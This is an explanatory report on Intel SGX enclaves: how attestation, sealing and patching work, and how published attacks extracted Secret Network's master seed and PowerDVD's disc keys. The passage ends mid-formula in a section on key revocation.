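# How deployed systems that relied on trusted hardware have fared

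## What enclaves promise and how attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel brought the idea to ordinary PCs in autumn 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reserves a protected region of memory, called an enclave, for a single program. Newer designs from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine. Companies have since used TEEs to build private blockchains, copy protection for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, and the part of the messaging app Signal that finds which of a user's contacts also have the app. Some researchers now want to use TEEs to prove how a developer trained an AI model. All of these uses depend on the chip's owner being unable to extract the secrets it holds.

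The owner of a computer can normally read anything on it. Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with them. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud company can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction.

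A clinic that rents a server to analyse its patients' records cannot inspect the server, and a contract will not stop a dishonest administrator at the cloud company from copying the records out of memory. If the analysis runs in an enclave, the data leave the processor only in encrypted form, and no software on the server can read the encryption key. The clinic no longer has to trust everyone with administrator access. It still has to trust Intel, but as Aumasson and Merino wrote in *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice*, an outside review from 2016, "You have to trust Intel anyway if you use an Intel CPU".

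The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, describes what the clinic gets in return for that trust. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot view the data in the TEE, and integrity means that they cannot alter the data or the code. The clinic needs confidentiality to protect its patients and integrity to rely on the results.

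### The attestation chain

None of this helps the clinic unless it can tell that its program is running in a real enclave and not in software that imitates one. Remote attestation gives the clinic evidence it can check over a network, in the form of a signed statement of what code is running in a TEE and on what hardware.

The clinic first writes its program with no secrets in it, because the program is sent to the server unencrypted and the operator can read it. When the server loads the program into an enclave, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of the enclave's initial contents, called the measurement. If the operator changes even one instruction before loading, the measurement changes.

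Next the processor makes a local report, which contains the measurement and the identity of the program's developer. It authenticates the report with a secret key that only one other enclave on the same machine can use. This step uses symmetric cryptography, in which the same key both makes and checks the proof (Anati 2016, *SGX TCB Recovery*), so no one outside the machine can verify a local report.

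Every SGX machine has a quoting enclave, a program that Intel writes and signs. It verifies the local report, copies the measurement into a document called a quote, and signs the quote with the machine's attestation key. An outsider can check that signature without holding the key.

The clinic now checks the quote. In the first version of SGX, it would have sent the quote to an Intel server and received a verdict. In the newer scheme, which Intel (2023) describes in its guidance on grace periods, the clinic downloads reference data from Intel and checks the quote itself. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists the usual checks for its virtual-machine version, and they also apply to SGX. The signature must trace back to a certificate from Intel, the processor's security version must be recent enough, and the measurement must match the program that the clinic wrote. The clinic can also send a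 random number at the start and check that the quote contains it, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new.

Both the signature and the measurement matter. A valid signature alone, as ANSSI observes, shows that a TEE somewhere produced the document, but not that the TEE is running the clinic's program.

The clinic sends nothing sensitive until these checks pass. The quote can include a small amount of data chosen by the enclave, typically a fresh public key. The clinic encrypts the password to its patient records with that key and sends the result to the server, where only the enclave can decrypt it.

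### Sealing, trusted status and TCB recovery

An enclave's memory does not survive a restart, so SGX lets an enclave seal its secrets, which means storing them on disk encrypted with a key that only that processor can derive. The processor derives the key from a random number that Intel burns into each chip at the factory. According to *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020), Intel keeps no record of this number. The processor also mixes in either the enclave's measurement, so that only the identical program can recover the data, or the developer's identity, so that the next version of the program can too. The operating system stores the sealed file but cannot read it. The quoting enclave keeps the attestation key in a sealed file, so anyone who obtains the quoting enclave's sealing key can recover the attestation key.

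Intel planned for some flaws in its processors. SGX's security depends on what Intel calls the trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of the chip, its microcode (the updatable low-level instructions inside the processor) and Intel's own enclaves. A quote shows which security version of the TCB the machine runs. If that version includes every fix on Intel's list, the machine has trusted status, which the newer scheme labels "UpToDate". If not, it is out of date. Intermediate verdicts cover machines that have the fixes but run with a risky feature switched on, and flaws that the enclave's own code has to guard against. Intel concedes that, for these flaws, its reference data cannot show whether the program contains the necessary defence.

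TCB recovery restores trust after a flaw is found. Intel issues a fix and later stops treating unpatched machines as trusted. The processor derives its keys partly from its security version number. A chip with old microcode cannot derive the keys of a newer version, so an unpatched machine cannot be passed off as a patched one. Some parts cannot be updated. Aumasson and Merino noted in 2016 that the memory encryption is built into the hardware and that Intel cannot patch it.

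Fixes for SGX flaws are slow to reach owners. In *SoK*, a survey better known as SGX.Fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured the delay. Under the older attestation scheme, a microcode fix counts only if it arrives through the BIOS, the start-up firmware that each computer maker adapts and tests for its own models. The researchers collected every BIOS update they could find from six makers and searched them for the fixes to six serious SGX flaws. The typical maker took 52 days after public disclosure to cover half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix and owners who never installed one. Intel has since made it possible to load some fixes on server processors from the operating system, so those fixes no longer depend on the computer maker.

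Intel also deliberately delays declaring unfixed machines out of date, because doing so on the day of disclosure would force services to turn away large numbers of customers who had not yet had a chance to update. Intel disclosed a group of SGX flaws on 9 August 2022, and SGX.Fail found that affected machines still had trusted status two months later. Intel had scheduled the recovery for as late as March 2023, but brought it forward to November 2022 for some machines after hearing from the researchers.

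A service that checks quotes itself can now get the stricter reference values on the day of disclosure, but only if it requests them. In 2023 the stricter values became the default six to eight weeks after disclosure. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* now gives the interval as 12 months. For flaws in its virtual-machine TEE that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, the default changes on 10 February 2027. Until then, a service on the default setting will accept machines that lack a fix Intel has already published, because "UpToDate" means only that a machine meets reference values that can be a year old.

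Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops looking for flaws in it, and a service that uses the newest reference values will no longer get a positive attestation result from it.

### Which attackers the design covers

SGX's designers assumed that the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) are hostile. They did not try to stop an owner from switching the machine off. They also largely left it to others to deal with side channels, which are unintended sources of information about a computation, such as its timing or the pattern of its memory accesses. The SGAxe paper quotes Intel's view that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer".

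The parties disagree about physical attacks. In 2025, research teams published three attacks that used a memory-bus interposer, a device placed between processor and memory that records or alters the traffic. Two of the three exploited deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Intel (2025) replied that the first two attacks fell outside what its memory encryption protects against, as it had stated in a 2021 publication, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. The third attack extended the method to the newest servers, and Intel maintained its position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement.

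Customers could reasonably have expected enclaves to protect against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the people a TEE should keep out. It counts bus monitoring as a basic physical attack within scope and excludes only more laborious ones, such as scraping down the chip or probing it with an electron microscope. ANSSI complains that cloud providers often present the technology as equal to running a program on one's own premises, although the chip vendors exclude physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

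Intel has the stronger case about what it wrote down, though its critics are more convincing about what buyers were led to expect. Either way, anyone relying on an enclave faces the same practical difficulty. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of confidential virtual machines rely on cloud companies they trust to guard the hardware, yet attestation does not tell them who operates the machine. The clinic would get an equally valid quote whether the machine was in a locked data centre or somebody's garage. On a permissionless network, which any machine may join if it passes automatic checks, the attacker can buy the machine. Looking beyond physical attacks, ANSSI advises against relying on the technology at all when the cloud provider may be hostile, because an active attacker has too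 many known weaknesses to choose from.

### What a stolen attestation key destroys

If an attacker reads the memory of the clinic's enclave, the patients' records are no longer confidential. But the damage is limited to that enclave, and if the attacker can only read, the results of the analysis are still correct.

A stolen attestation key is much worse. The SGAxe paper calls the key "the only differentiating factor" between a secure enclave on genuine Intel hardware and a simulator that protects nothing. An attacker who has the key can run the clinic's program in ordinary memory, write a quote containing the right measurement, and sign it, and the quote will pass every check. The clinic then sends its password and the attacker reads it, so confidentiality is lost. Integrity is lost too, because the attacker can change the program or invent its output and the clinic will accept the results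 as coming from a genuine enclave. A forged quote does just as much harm to a service that uses attestation only as proof and sends the enclave no secrets.

The attacker can use a key from any machine, as long as the clinic's checks accept its signature, so they don't need to break into the clinic's own server either. Every other party that accepts the signature is exposed in the same way.

The first version of SGX made this worse for the sake of privacy. Its signatures showed that a quote came from some member of a large group of processors, but not which one. According to the SGAxe paper, one stolen key could forge quotes for a group of millions in the fully anonymous mode. Intel did not recommend that mode by default. In the other mode, a service could at least tell that the forged quotes came from a different machine.

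Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) had already stolen such a key by then, in *Foreshadow*. Their attack exploited the fact that modern processors carry out instructions before they have finished checking whether the program may see the data. The processor discards the forbidden result but leaves traces from which an attacker can recover the data. Foreshadow read the entire contents of enclaves this way, including Intel's quoting enclave. The researchers extracted attestation keys and used them to convince a remote party that it was talking to a genuine enclave, when the code was running outside SGX under their full control. They could also change sealed files without the owner being able to notice. The attack did not depend on any mistake in the victim's program, which did not even have to be running.

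Intel responded with microcode updates and then with new chips. In 2020, SGAxe showed that an attacker could still extract the attestation key from a fully updated machine with Intel's countermeasures in place. The attack recovered the quoting enclave's sealing key through a different leak and used it to unseal the attestation key. The researchers had reported the underlying flaw to Intel in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for June 2020.

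### Attacks by processor generation

van Schaik and colleagues sorted the published attacks on SGX in their survey by what leaks and by who has to repair it. In the first group the attacker watches which parts of memory an enclave touches, or which branch of its code it takes, through caches and other components that programs on the same chip share. If those choices depend on a secret key, the attacker can work out the key. The developer has to fix this, by writing code whose behaviour does not vary with the secret. That is feasible for standard encryption routines and hard for most other software.

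Speculative execution attacks manipulate the processor's predictions about which instructions come next, so that it briefly runs an unintended fragment of the enclave's code and leaves traces of a secret. The developer is again mainly responsible for preventing this, and must compile the program with special barriers. The developer is also mainly responsible for ordinary programming errors inside the enclave.

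Foreshadow is one of the attacks that leak enclave data directly. A hostile operating system can move an enclave's memory out and back in at any time, and several attacks use those moves to push the data through a part of the processor that leaks. Developers can't prevent this, and only Intel can fix it, with new microcode and a TCB recovery.

Intel must also defend against most attacks that use voltage or power. An attacker can lower the processor's voltage at the right moment to cause calculation errors, then derive an encryption key from the faulty results. Other attackers infer keys from how much power the chip draws. Intel closed off the software controls and meters that made these attacks possible. It treats attacks that change the voltage from outside the chip as beyond SGX's threat model.

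The survey then sets ten attacks, or families of attack, that lie within the threat model against eight generations of processor.

| Processor generation | Year in the survey | Attacks that affected it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skylake, Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake | 2015–2017 | 9 each |
| Coffee Lake Refresh, Whiskey Lake | 2018–2019 | 8 each |
| Comet Lake | 2020 | 5 |
| Ice Lake | 2021 | 5 |
| Rocket Lake | 2021 | 3 |

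The numbers fall partly because security improved. Foreshadow, for example, does not work on chips from 2018 or later. But researchers had also had six more years to work on Skylake than on Rocket Lake. ÆPIC Leak affected only the two newest designs. Downfall, published in 2023, affected all eight generations. Intel supplied microcode fixes for seven of them but not for Skylake, which it no longer supported.

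The harm caused by a broken processor depends on how each service used it. It depends on what secret was at stake, and whether a single theft exposed one user or everybody. It also depends on who held the machine: a cloud company with a reputation to lose, a film viewer with a disc drive, or an anonymous member of a network. Two other factors are whether the flaw broke the isolation of one enclave or exposed the attestation key behind all of them, and how long the repair took, counted from disclosure to the day the service stopped accepting vulnerable machines. Known abuse matters too, but a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened. Van Bulck and colleagues warned that Foreshadow leaves no trace in typical log files, and that an attacker with control of the operating system could probably erase whatever else remained.

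## Secret Network: one master key in every node, extracted in 2022

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, called nodes. On most blockchains anyone can read the whole ledger, including the data of smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that move money and other assets by fixed rules. Secret Network relies on SGX to keep the data of its smart contracts hidden. It launched these contracts in September 2020, and by early October 2022 the network had a market value of about $150 million, according to van Schaik and colleagues. *SGXonerated* (Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls Secret Network the first public deployment of smart contracts that run in TEEs.

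If Alice sends Bob $5 on an ordinary blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can look up the amount, both addresses and both balances. Secret Network's private tokens were supposed to hide Bob's address, the amount and the balances. Alice's address stayed visible because she had to pay the transaction fee in SCRT, the network's own currency, whose transactions are public. The most widely used private token had about 36,000 accounts. The network also had private versions of bitcoin, ether and coins pegged to the dollar. People could trade and lend on it, or buy digital collectibles (NFTs) with contents that only the owner could open. The film director Quentin Tarantino released a collection of these.

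Other projects hide such data with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. These proofs take a lot of computing power. Secret Network's documentation page *SGX-SPS Security & Reliability* gives speed and flexibility as reasons for using enclaves instead.

### One seed for every node

Every node has to run the contracts and reach the same result, so every node's enclave must be able to decrypt every message and balance. Secret Network gave all the enclaves the same master secret, a random 256-bit number called the consensus seed.

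Secret Network's *Overview* of its encryption describes how the other keys are derived from the seed. The enclaves derive a private key from the seed, and the network publishes the matching public key. A user's wallet combines that public key with the user's own private key to create an encryption key for the transaction. An enclave computes the same encryption key by combining the network's private key with the user's public key, and can then read the message. Another key derived from the seed encrypts what the contracts store, such as account balances.

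Anyone who has the seed can therefore read every transaction and balance, back to the first. The network generated the seed at launch, and no person was supposed to know it. The seed had never changed when the researchers examined the design in 2022.

According to Secret Network's documentation, a new node obtains the seed through attestation. The node's enclave produces a quote, and the operator publishes Intel's signed verdict on it on the blockchain. The enclaves of existing nodes then check that Intel trusts the machine and that the new enclave's measurement matches their own. If so, they encrypt the seed for the new enclave and publish the result. The new enclave seals the seed to disk so that the node does not have to repeat the procedure after every restart. Attestation therefore checked a machine's security only when it joined, and if somebody later found a flaw in its processor,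 the seed was already on its disk.

The network used proof of stake, not enclaves, to decide which transactions enter the ledger and in what order. Under proof of stake, nodes put down a deposit, and only the 80 nodes with the largest stakes could propose blocks of transactions. In October 2022, that required a stake of at least 38,692 SCRT, or about $35,100. Nodes that did not propose blocks received the seed without needing such a deposit. *SGX.Fail*, a 2023 talk by Genkin and Garman on the research, puts the cost of joining at 1 SCRT, less than a dollar. SCRT Labs, the company that develops the network, deliberately gave these nodes the seed so that websites for browsing the blockchain and tools for developers could query encrypted data. An attacker therefore had only to get past the enclave to obtain the seed, without risking the much larger sum needed to interfere with the ledger.

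### How the researchers extracted it

The researchers used ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in the part of the processor that handles interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. Software controls this part by reading and writing a small range of memory addresses, and Intel leaves most of the bytes in that range undefined. On the affected chips, a program that reads the undefined bytes gets data left over from the last transfer between two of the processor's caches, and this data can come from an enclave. *ÆPIC Leak*, by Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, describes the flaw as the first processor bug to leak such data without a side channel. An attacker can read secrets directly instead of inferring them from traces in the cache, as Foreshadow required.

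Only privileged software, such as the operating system, can read those addresses, but a node's operator controls the operating system. The operator can also make an enclave's contents leak while its program isn't running, by moving the enclave's memory out and back in. Borrello and colleagues extracted SGX attestation keys this way within seconds. They reported the flaw to Intel in December 2021, and Intel disclosed it on 9 August 2022. Intel's advisory, *2022.2 IPU* (2022), rates the severity as medium, 6.0 out of 10. The scoring system gives a lower score to a flaw that requires high privileges, which makes sense for an ordinary computer but very little sense for an enclave.

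Secret Network was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, though people in its community believed it was not. The documentation said that nodes had to be servers, and Borrello and colleagues had not attacked any processor with the required server feature. In fact, the network accepted other machines too. Even a real restriction to servers would not have helped, because Intel builds some server processors on the same designs as its desktop chips, with the same flaws. The researchers bought a server with one of these processors, from the Rocket Lake generation. Intel's service gave it trusted status even though it ran unpatched microcode. They followed the network's ordinary instructions for setting up a node, and the existing nodes sent it the seed.

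The researchers now had the seed in a sealed file on their own disk. The enclave has to derive the sealing key to open the file, so they had it open the file, stopped it just after it derived the key and used ÆPIC Leak to read the key from memory. The flaw exposes only parts of the memory it reaches, so they got the key in fragments. The AES cipher expands each key into a series of further keys by a fixed rule, and fragments of two neighbouring keys in the series were enough to calculate the missing pieces and work back to the original. The researchers did not know where in the series their fragments came from, so they tried each position. The file carries a check value that matches only with the correct key, which let them confirm the key and recover the seed.

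The researchers extracted the server's attestation key by a similar method and argue that an attacker could use such a key to obtain the seed for a node running entirely outside SGX.

Two teams began this work independently before joining up. One built an attack specifically for Secret Network, and the other used a general tool for running enclaves without SGX hardware. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the web page that accompanies the paper, says that any motivated security expert would eventually have done the same.

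### What the seed exposed

With the seed, the researchers could have reconstructed the balances and transfer histories of everyone who had used the network's private tokens, but they decrypted only their own data. They recovered the recipient and amount of a payment they had sent on the live network, and they used keys derived from the seed to open the hidden image in an NFT they had created. They also set up a public demonstration on the test network, where visitors could decrypt any transaction.

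They also wanted to prove that they had held the live network's master key, without publishing it, so they derived the network's private key from the seed and signed a message with it. Anyone can check that signature against the public key that the network publishes. After signing, they disposed of the live network's keys.

The researchers thought bulk surveillance of people's finances was the most worrying use of the seed. An attacker could also read other people's trades and trade ahead of them. An attacker could not forge coins or rewrite the ledger, because the network never relied on enclaves to prevent either. Guy Zyskind, the chief executive of SCRT Labs, said in The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) that the network "intentionally does not rely on SGX for correctness – only privacy". The researchers agree, except that if the hidden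 part of an NFT contains a password or key, whoever reads it can steal what it unlocks.

SCRT Labs deserves credit for this separation. The researchers also acknowledge that the company's documentation had told users that if SGX were broken, they would lose their privacy but the ledger would remain intact. Investors seemed untroubled. SCRT fell only about 2% after the disclosure, according to Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All*, though it had already lost 85% of its value that year.

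### Eight weeks with the door open

From 9 August 2022, anyone could download working code for ÆPIC Leak, but Intel's attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines under a plan that ran to March 2023.

The same plan covered a second group of flaws, known as MMIO Stale Data. Intel credits their discovery mainly to its own employees, and the first advisories date from June 2022. When an attacker makes misaligned or wrongly sized requests to a device's memory, the processor can leak stale data, which can include the keys that enclaves derive for sealing. Unlike ÆPIC Leak, the MMIO flaws affected all eight processor generations in the survey by van Schaik and colleagues.

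Intel had postponed this kind of deadline before. It had planned to begin enforcing an earlier round of fixes on 19 July 2022, but then announced a delay, aiming to enforce them by 18 April 2023. Sahira_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, posted the announcement, *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date*, and cited feedback from partners and functional problems on some of the affected products.

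Genkin and Garman point to a conflict among Intel's customers. Secret Network needed Intel to reject vulnerable machines at once, while other companies needed months to get BIOS updates to their own customers. All of them used the same attestation service and got the same timetable.

The researchers confirmed on 1 October that the attack worked on Secret Network. Secret Network (2022), the company's public account, dates their warning to 3 October and the company's first countermeasure, a freeze on registrations, to the following day. The researchers' web page gives both 4 and 5 October for the freeze. SCRT Labs cancelled its access credentials with Intel's attestation service so that nobody could obtain a new attestation for a Secret Network enclave. The company responded quickly to the warning, but the flaw had already been public for eight weeks.

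A vulnerable machine that already held a verdict from Intel might have received the seed despite the freeze, and the network could not grow until the freeze ended. SCRT Labs therefore needed a way to tell vulnerable machines from safe ones while Intel trusted both. Intel's reports contained a group number that depends on the processor's design and microcode version. Intel does not publish what the numbers mean, but it worked with SCRT Labs and the researchers to identify those that belonged to machines with ÆPIC Leak.

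An upgrade on 2 November put the new filter into effect, expelled the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets. The nodes could return only after being patched. According to van Schaik and colleagues, the network still admitted machines with the MMIO flaws, although their own web page lists those machines as excluded too.

Intel brought its own deadline forward to 29 November 2022, but it left out popular servers and desktops, which kept their trusted status until January 2023.

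SCRT Labs told its users about the attack on 29 November, eight weeks after learning of it. The company says all parties agreed to the delay so that nobody else would exploit the flaw. Such a delay is normal practice and probably right, but throughout October and November people kept sending private transactions under a seed that the company knew outsiders had extracted.

The researchers recommend that networks like this freeze registrations automatically whenever somebody publishes a serious flaw in SGX. A freeze would have shut out new attackers on 9 August. SCRT Labs chose other measures, including a closer relationship with Intel and a rule that new nodes must be server-class machines. The researchers' machine was a server, so that rule alone would not have kept them out.

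### The arithmetic of a shared secret

Putting the same seed in every node would be risky even if each node were quite secure. Suppose there are n nodes, and that for each of them there is a probability p that somebody extracts the seed. Suppose also that what happens to one node has no bearing on the others. A single node keeps the seed safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the network loses its seed is therefore

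1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a network of 100 nodes has a 63% chance of losing the seed, since (0.99)^100 is about 0.37. The chance is about 10% with 10 nodes and 87% with 200. To keep it to 1% with 100 nodes, each node would have to be about a hundred times safer, with p near 0.01%.

If each of the 100 nodes guarded a separate secret, the chance of at least one leak would still be 63%, but the expected loss would be 1% of the data. When every node holds the same secret, any leak exposes all the data, so the expected loss is 63%. Adding nodes to make a blockchain harder to shut down or corrupt also makes a seed shared in this way easier to steal.

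Processors of the same generation share flaws, so real nodes do not fail independently. If all 100 nodes had identical chips and their security depended only on the chip, either all of them would be breached or none would, and the chance of losing the seed would be nearer 1% than 63%. On this calculation alone, uniform hardware might seem safer.

On a permissionless network, though, an attacker can add a vulnerable node instead of waiting for an existing one to fail. If the nodes have different probabilities of failing, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which equals 1 if any node's probability is 1, regardless of the number and quality of the other nodes. The researchers bought a server that they expected to be vulnerable and added it as such a node. Borrello and colleagues had warned in their paper that an attacker needs only one up-to-date machine to extract an enclave's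 secrets.

A network can reduce this risk by requiring more than a valid quote. Oasis, a competitor describing its own product, says that its nodes must also meet stake requirements and be approved by the network's governance, and that it erases old keys so that a later theft does not expose earlier transactions. These measures address the problems at Secret Network, where joining cost less than a dollar and the key to the first transaction was still in use two years later.

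### Whether anybody else took the seed

SCRT Labs says that, to the best of its knowledge, no malicious actor exploited the flaw before the company dealt with it. The company checked the hardware records that nodes leave on the blockchain when they register, and found that fewer than 5% of the nodes that had joined were vulnerable. About 20 vulnerable machines had joined since 9 August, including the researchers' own, and the company could link nearly all of the others to people it knew and considered harmless. It said it was confident that no data had leaked.

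The researchers answer that nobody can know for certain. They divide the attack into two phases. In the first, Prepare, an attacker gets a vulnerable machine to accept the seed, which takes no special skill. In the second, Exploit, the attacker extracts the seed from the sealed file, offline and with no time limit. The freeze stopped further preparation, but anyone who had already prepared could still extract the seed years later. Some operators may have prepared without realising it, by running an ordinary node on a vulnerable machine. The upgrade of 2 November deleted secrets from the expelled nodes, but an operator could have copied the sealed file beforehand, since the operating system treats it like any other file.

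An attacker could also prepare without leaving a record on the blockchain. Someone who already ran a safe node could get its enclave to encrypt the seed for a second, vulnerable machine, and never submit the registration. The second machine needed a verdict from Intel from before the freeze, but no contact with the network. SCRT Labs calls such offline attacks theoretically possible but "not plausible here", without explaining why.

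If most of the machines the company could see in its review belonged to known operators with a stake in the network, the chance that one of them extracted the seed is fairly small. However, its count of 20 leaves out vulnerable machines that joined before 9 August, which held the same seed. The evidence supports "no known malicious use", but it doesn't justify confidence that no data leaked, because the theft would have taken place on the thief's own machine. Blockworks quotes the researchers as saying that "all past transactions are compromised", which overstates the case if it means that somebody has actually read them.

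Either way, the company cannot restore the old guarantee by changing the seed, because the encrypted transactions are public and anyone may have kept a copy. An attacker who has the seed from 2022, or later extracts it from a file kept since then, can read every transaction made under it. Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that nobody can ever guarantee the privacy of transactions made under a leaked seed.

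SCRT Labs could protect later transactions by changing the seed, but the original design made this difficult. The company changed the seed in version 1.7.1 of the network's software, which came before a May 2023 vote on version 1.9 (Secret Network, 2023). Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that the upgrade left existing data encrypted under the original seed. Nodes still needed that data, so each new node received both the old seed and the new one. Anyone who broke into a node after the change could still read the network's history from the beginning. The company said a method for moving old data to a new key was still in development. Even that would help only against future thieves, because it would not protect copies of the old ciphertext.

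The upgrade also gave SCRT Labs a larger role. The network had created its first seed itself at launch, but existing nodes obtained the second seed from a server that the company runs, after proving with a fresh attestation quote that they were genuine.

Users already had to trust SCRT Labs more than they may have realised. Jean-Louis and colleagues found that existing enclaves would send their keys to any new version of the software that the company had signed. The company could therefore have written a version that decrypts everything and run it on its own machine. The researchers consider this backdoor unintentional. They also found that an operator could trace who was paying whom without breaking SGX, by watching which database entries the enclave fetched during a transfer. An operator could also work out balances and amounts by replaying transactions in the enclave. SCRT Labs has since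 added defences against replay, but when the study appeared it had not fixed the leak that reveals the recipient.

Secret Network's documentation still describes attacks on SGX as "often theoretical" and "rapidly addressed by Intel". In 2025, researchers used a physical attack to forge attestations on its test network. Secret Network then changed the seed again and stopped admitting new nodes.

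## Copy protection for Ultra HD Blu-ray and streaming video

A person who buys a film on Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K video, owns the disc, the drive and the computer that plays it. The computer has to decrypt the film to show it, so the keys must be somewhere in the buyer's machine. Copy protection, which the industry calls digital rights management (DRM), therefore has to hide the keys from the recipient of the film, whereas ordinary encryption protects the sender and recipient from third parties.

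The owner of a PC can replace the operating system, refuse updates, disconnect the machine from the internet and spend months trying to break the copy protection. Makers of player software have traditionally relied on obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to understand. This slows attackers down, but the keys still pass through memory that the owner can read. SGX looked like much better protection because Intel designed it assuming that the operating system is hostile.

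### The keys to a disc

Ultra HD discs use the second version of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which a cross-industry consortium maintains. The consortium published the first version but kept the second secret. Van Schaik and colleagues reconstructed the second version by reverse-engineering CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play these discs on a PC.

PowerDVD first sends the disc drive a certificate from the consortium, and the drive returns an identifier that proves the disc is an original pressing. PowerDVD must also hold device keys that the consortium has not revoked. It uses them to unlock a "media key" from a block of data on the disc, then combines the media key with the identifier to get the key that unlocks the film.

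The device keys are the most valuable secret here, because they work on many discs until the consortium revokes them. CyberLink therefore does not ship them with the program. When a customer first plays a disc, an enclave on the customer's PC sends a quote to CyberLink's server. If the server accepts the quote, it sends the device keys, and the enclave seals them to disk. A second enclave later uses them to decrypt films.

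### How the researchers got the keys

CyberLink's server sent keys even to machines that Intel had declared out of date. Researchers used Foreshadow, an attack public since 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake machine.

Next they wrote a short script that signed quotes with the stolen key, as Intel's quoting enclave would, but with any measurement they chose. They then took CyberLink's key-downloading program out of its enclave and ran it as ordinary software, where they could watch everything it did. The script supplied a quote with the genuine enclave's measurement. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this quote from a real one, so it sent the device keys.

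The server's reply had another layer of encryption, but CyberLink had hardcoded its key in the program. The reply also contained the key to the second enclave's encrypted code, so the researchers could read the secret AACS algorithms. They found nearly the same code, unprotected, in another file that came with PowerDVD. They think it was an internal debugging module that CyberLink shipped by mistake, in breach of the consortium's rules.

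To show that the keys worked, the researchers added them to a plug-in for VLC, a free video player, and played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX. PowerDVD needs both Windows and SGX. The researchers say the same keys would let someone clone discs.

The researchers consider the AACS protocol technically well designed, and this attack broke attestation, not the protocol's cryptography. CyberLink's server had to verify that its keys were going into an enclave. Because it accepted quotes from machines with known flaws, a valid quote proved only that somebody had a key from a genuine Intel chip.

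A stricter server would have rejected this quote, but it would not always have been safe. In autumn 2022, Intel still gave trusted status to machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, so a quote signed with an attestation key from one of them would have passed the stricter check too.

### Why CyberLink accepted unpatched machines

The slow spread of BIOS updates helps explain CyberLink's choice. Van Schaik and colleagues surveyed about 173,000 microcode updates and found a median delay of 52 days for the typical maker. About 5,300 of those updates were the first to fix a given attestation-breaking SGX flaw on a given product.

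Developers of ordinary software release fixes much faster. In an earlier study cited by the survey, they had a fix ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of flaws. Computer makers are more cautious because a faulty BIOS update can leave a machine unable to start, but they release security fixes somewhat faster than other updates. Across all Intel microcode updates, security-related or not, the median was 37 days at HP and MSI and 329 days at Lenovo. For the SGX fixes, HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. AMD's updates took a median of 98 days to reach customers, compared with 61 for Intel's.

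Even then, the owner has to install the update by hand, and most guidance advises against changing the BIOS unless necessary. Genkin and Garman describe PowerDVD's customers as a large and potentially non-technical group. Someone who sees a message about microcode after buying a 4K film is more likely to ask for a refund than to install the update.

Suppose researchers publish two serious SGX flaws a year, Intel withdraws trusted status immediately each time, and CyberLink requires that status for playback. With a median delay of 52 days, at least half of a typical maker's affected products would have no fix available for 104 days a year, assuming the two periods do not overlap. Customers who did not install each update on the day it appeared would be unable to play their discs for even longer. Those whose computer maker never issued a fix would permanently lose the ability to play them.

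If CyberLink accepts machines without trusted status, anyone with an old laptop can repeat the researchers' attack. Requiring that status would shut out many PowerDVD customers, because Intel has stopped putting SGX in new consumer processors and many of the ageing machines these customers rely on cannot reach trusted status. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the developer's dilemma, and they expected CyberLink to keep accepting unpatched machines after they had reported the attack.

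CyberLink's incentives made the lenient choice more likely. It loses sales and faces complaints if it turns customters away, whereas much of the loss from leaked device keys falls on film studios. The studios can use the licence terms to counter this, but CyberLink runs the server that decides which quotes to accept.

### Revoking keys on discs that people already own

If a player's device keys leak, the consortium can revoke them, but only for future releases. Nobody can update a disc after it is pressed, so the leaked keys will still open every disc pressed before the revocation.

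The consortium needs to lock out a few players without changing the keys in all the others. Giving each player its own key and encrypting the media key separately for every allowed player would require millions of entries on a disc, so AACS assigns keys to groups of players instead. It places the players at the tips of a tree in which each branch splits in two. For every branch and every smaller branch inside it, AACS has a key for the group of players on the larger branch but not the smaller one. A player can compute the keys only for the groups it belongs to.

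In a tree of 16 players, the consortium can shut out player 4 by encrypting the media key once, for every player except player 4. To shut out player 12 as well, it puts two encrypted copies of the key on each new disc, one for players 1 to 8 except player 4, and one for players 9 to 16 except player 12. The other fourteen players can each decrypt one of the copies, while players 4 and 12 can decrypt neither.

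A player does not have to store a key for every group. If the tree splits h times between trunk and tip, the player stores

1 + 2 + … + h = h(h + 1)/2

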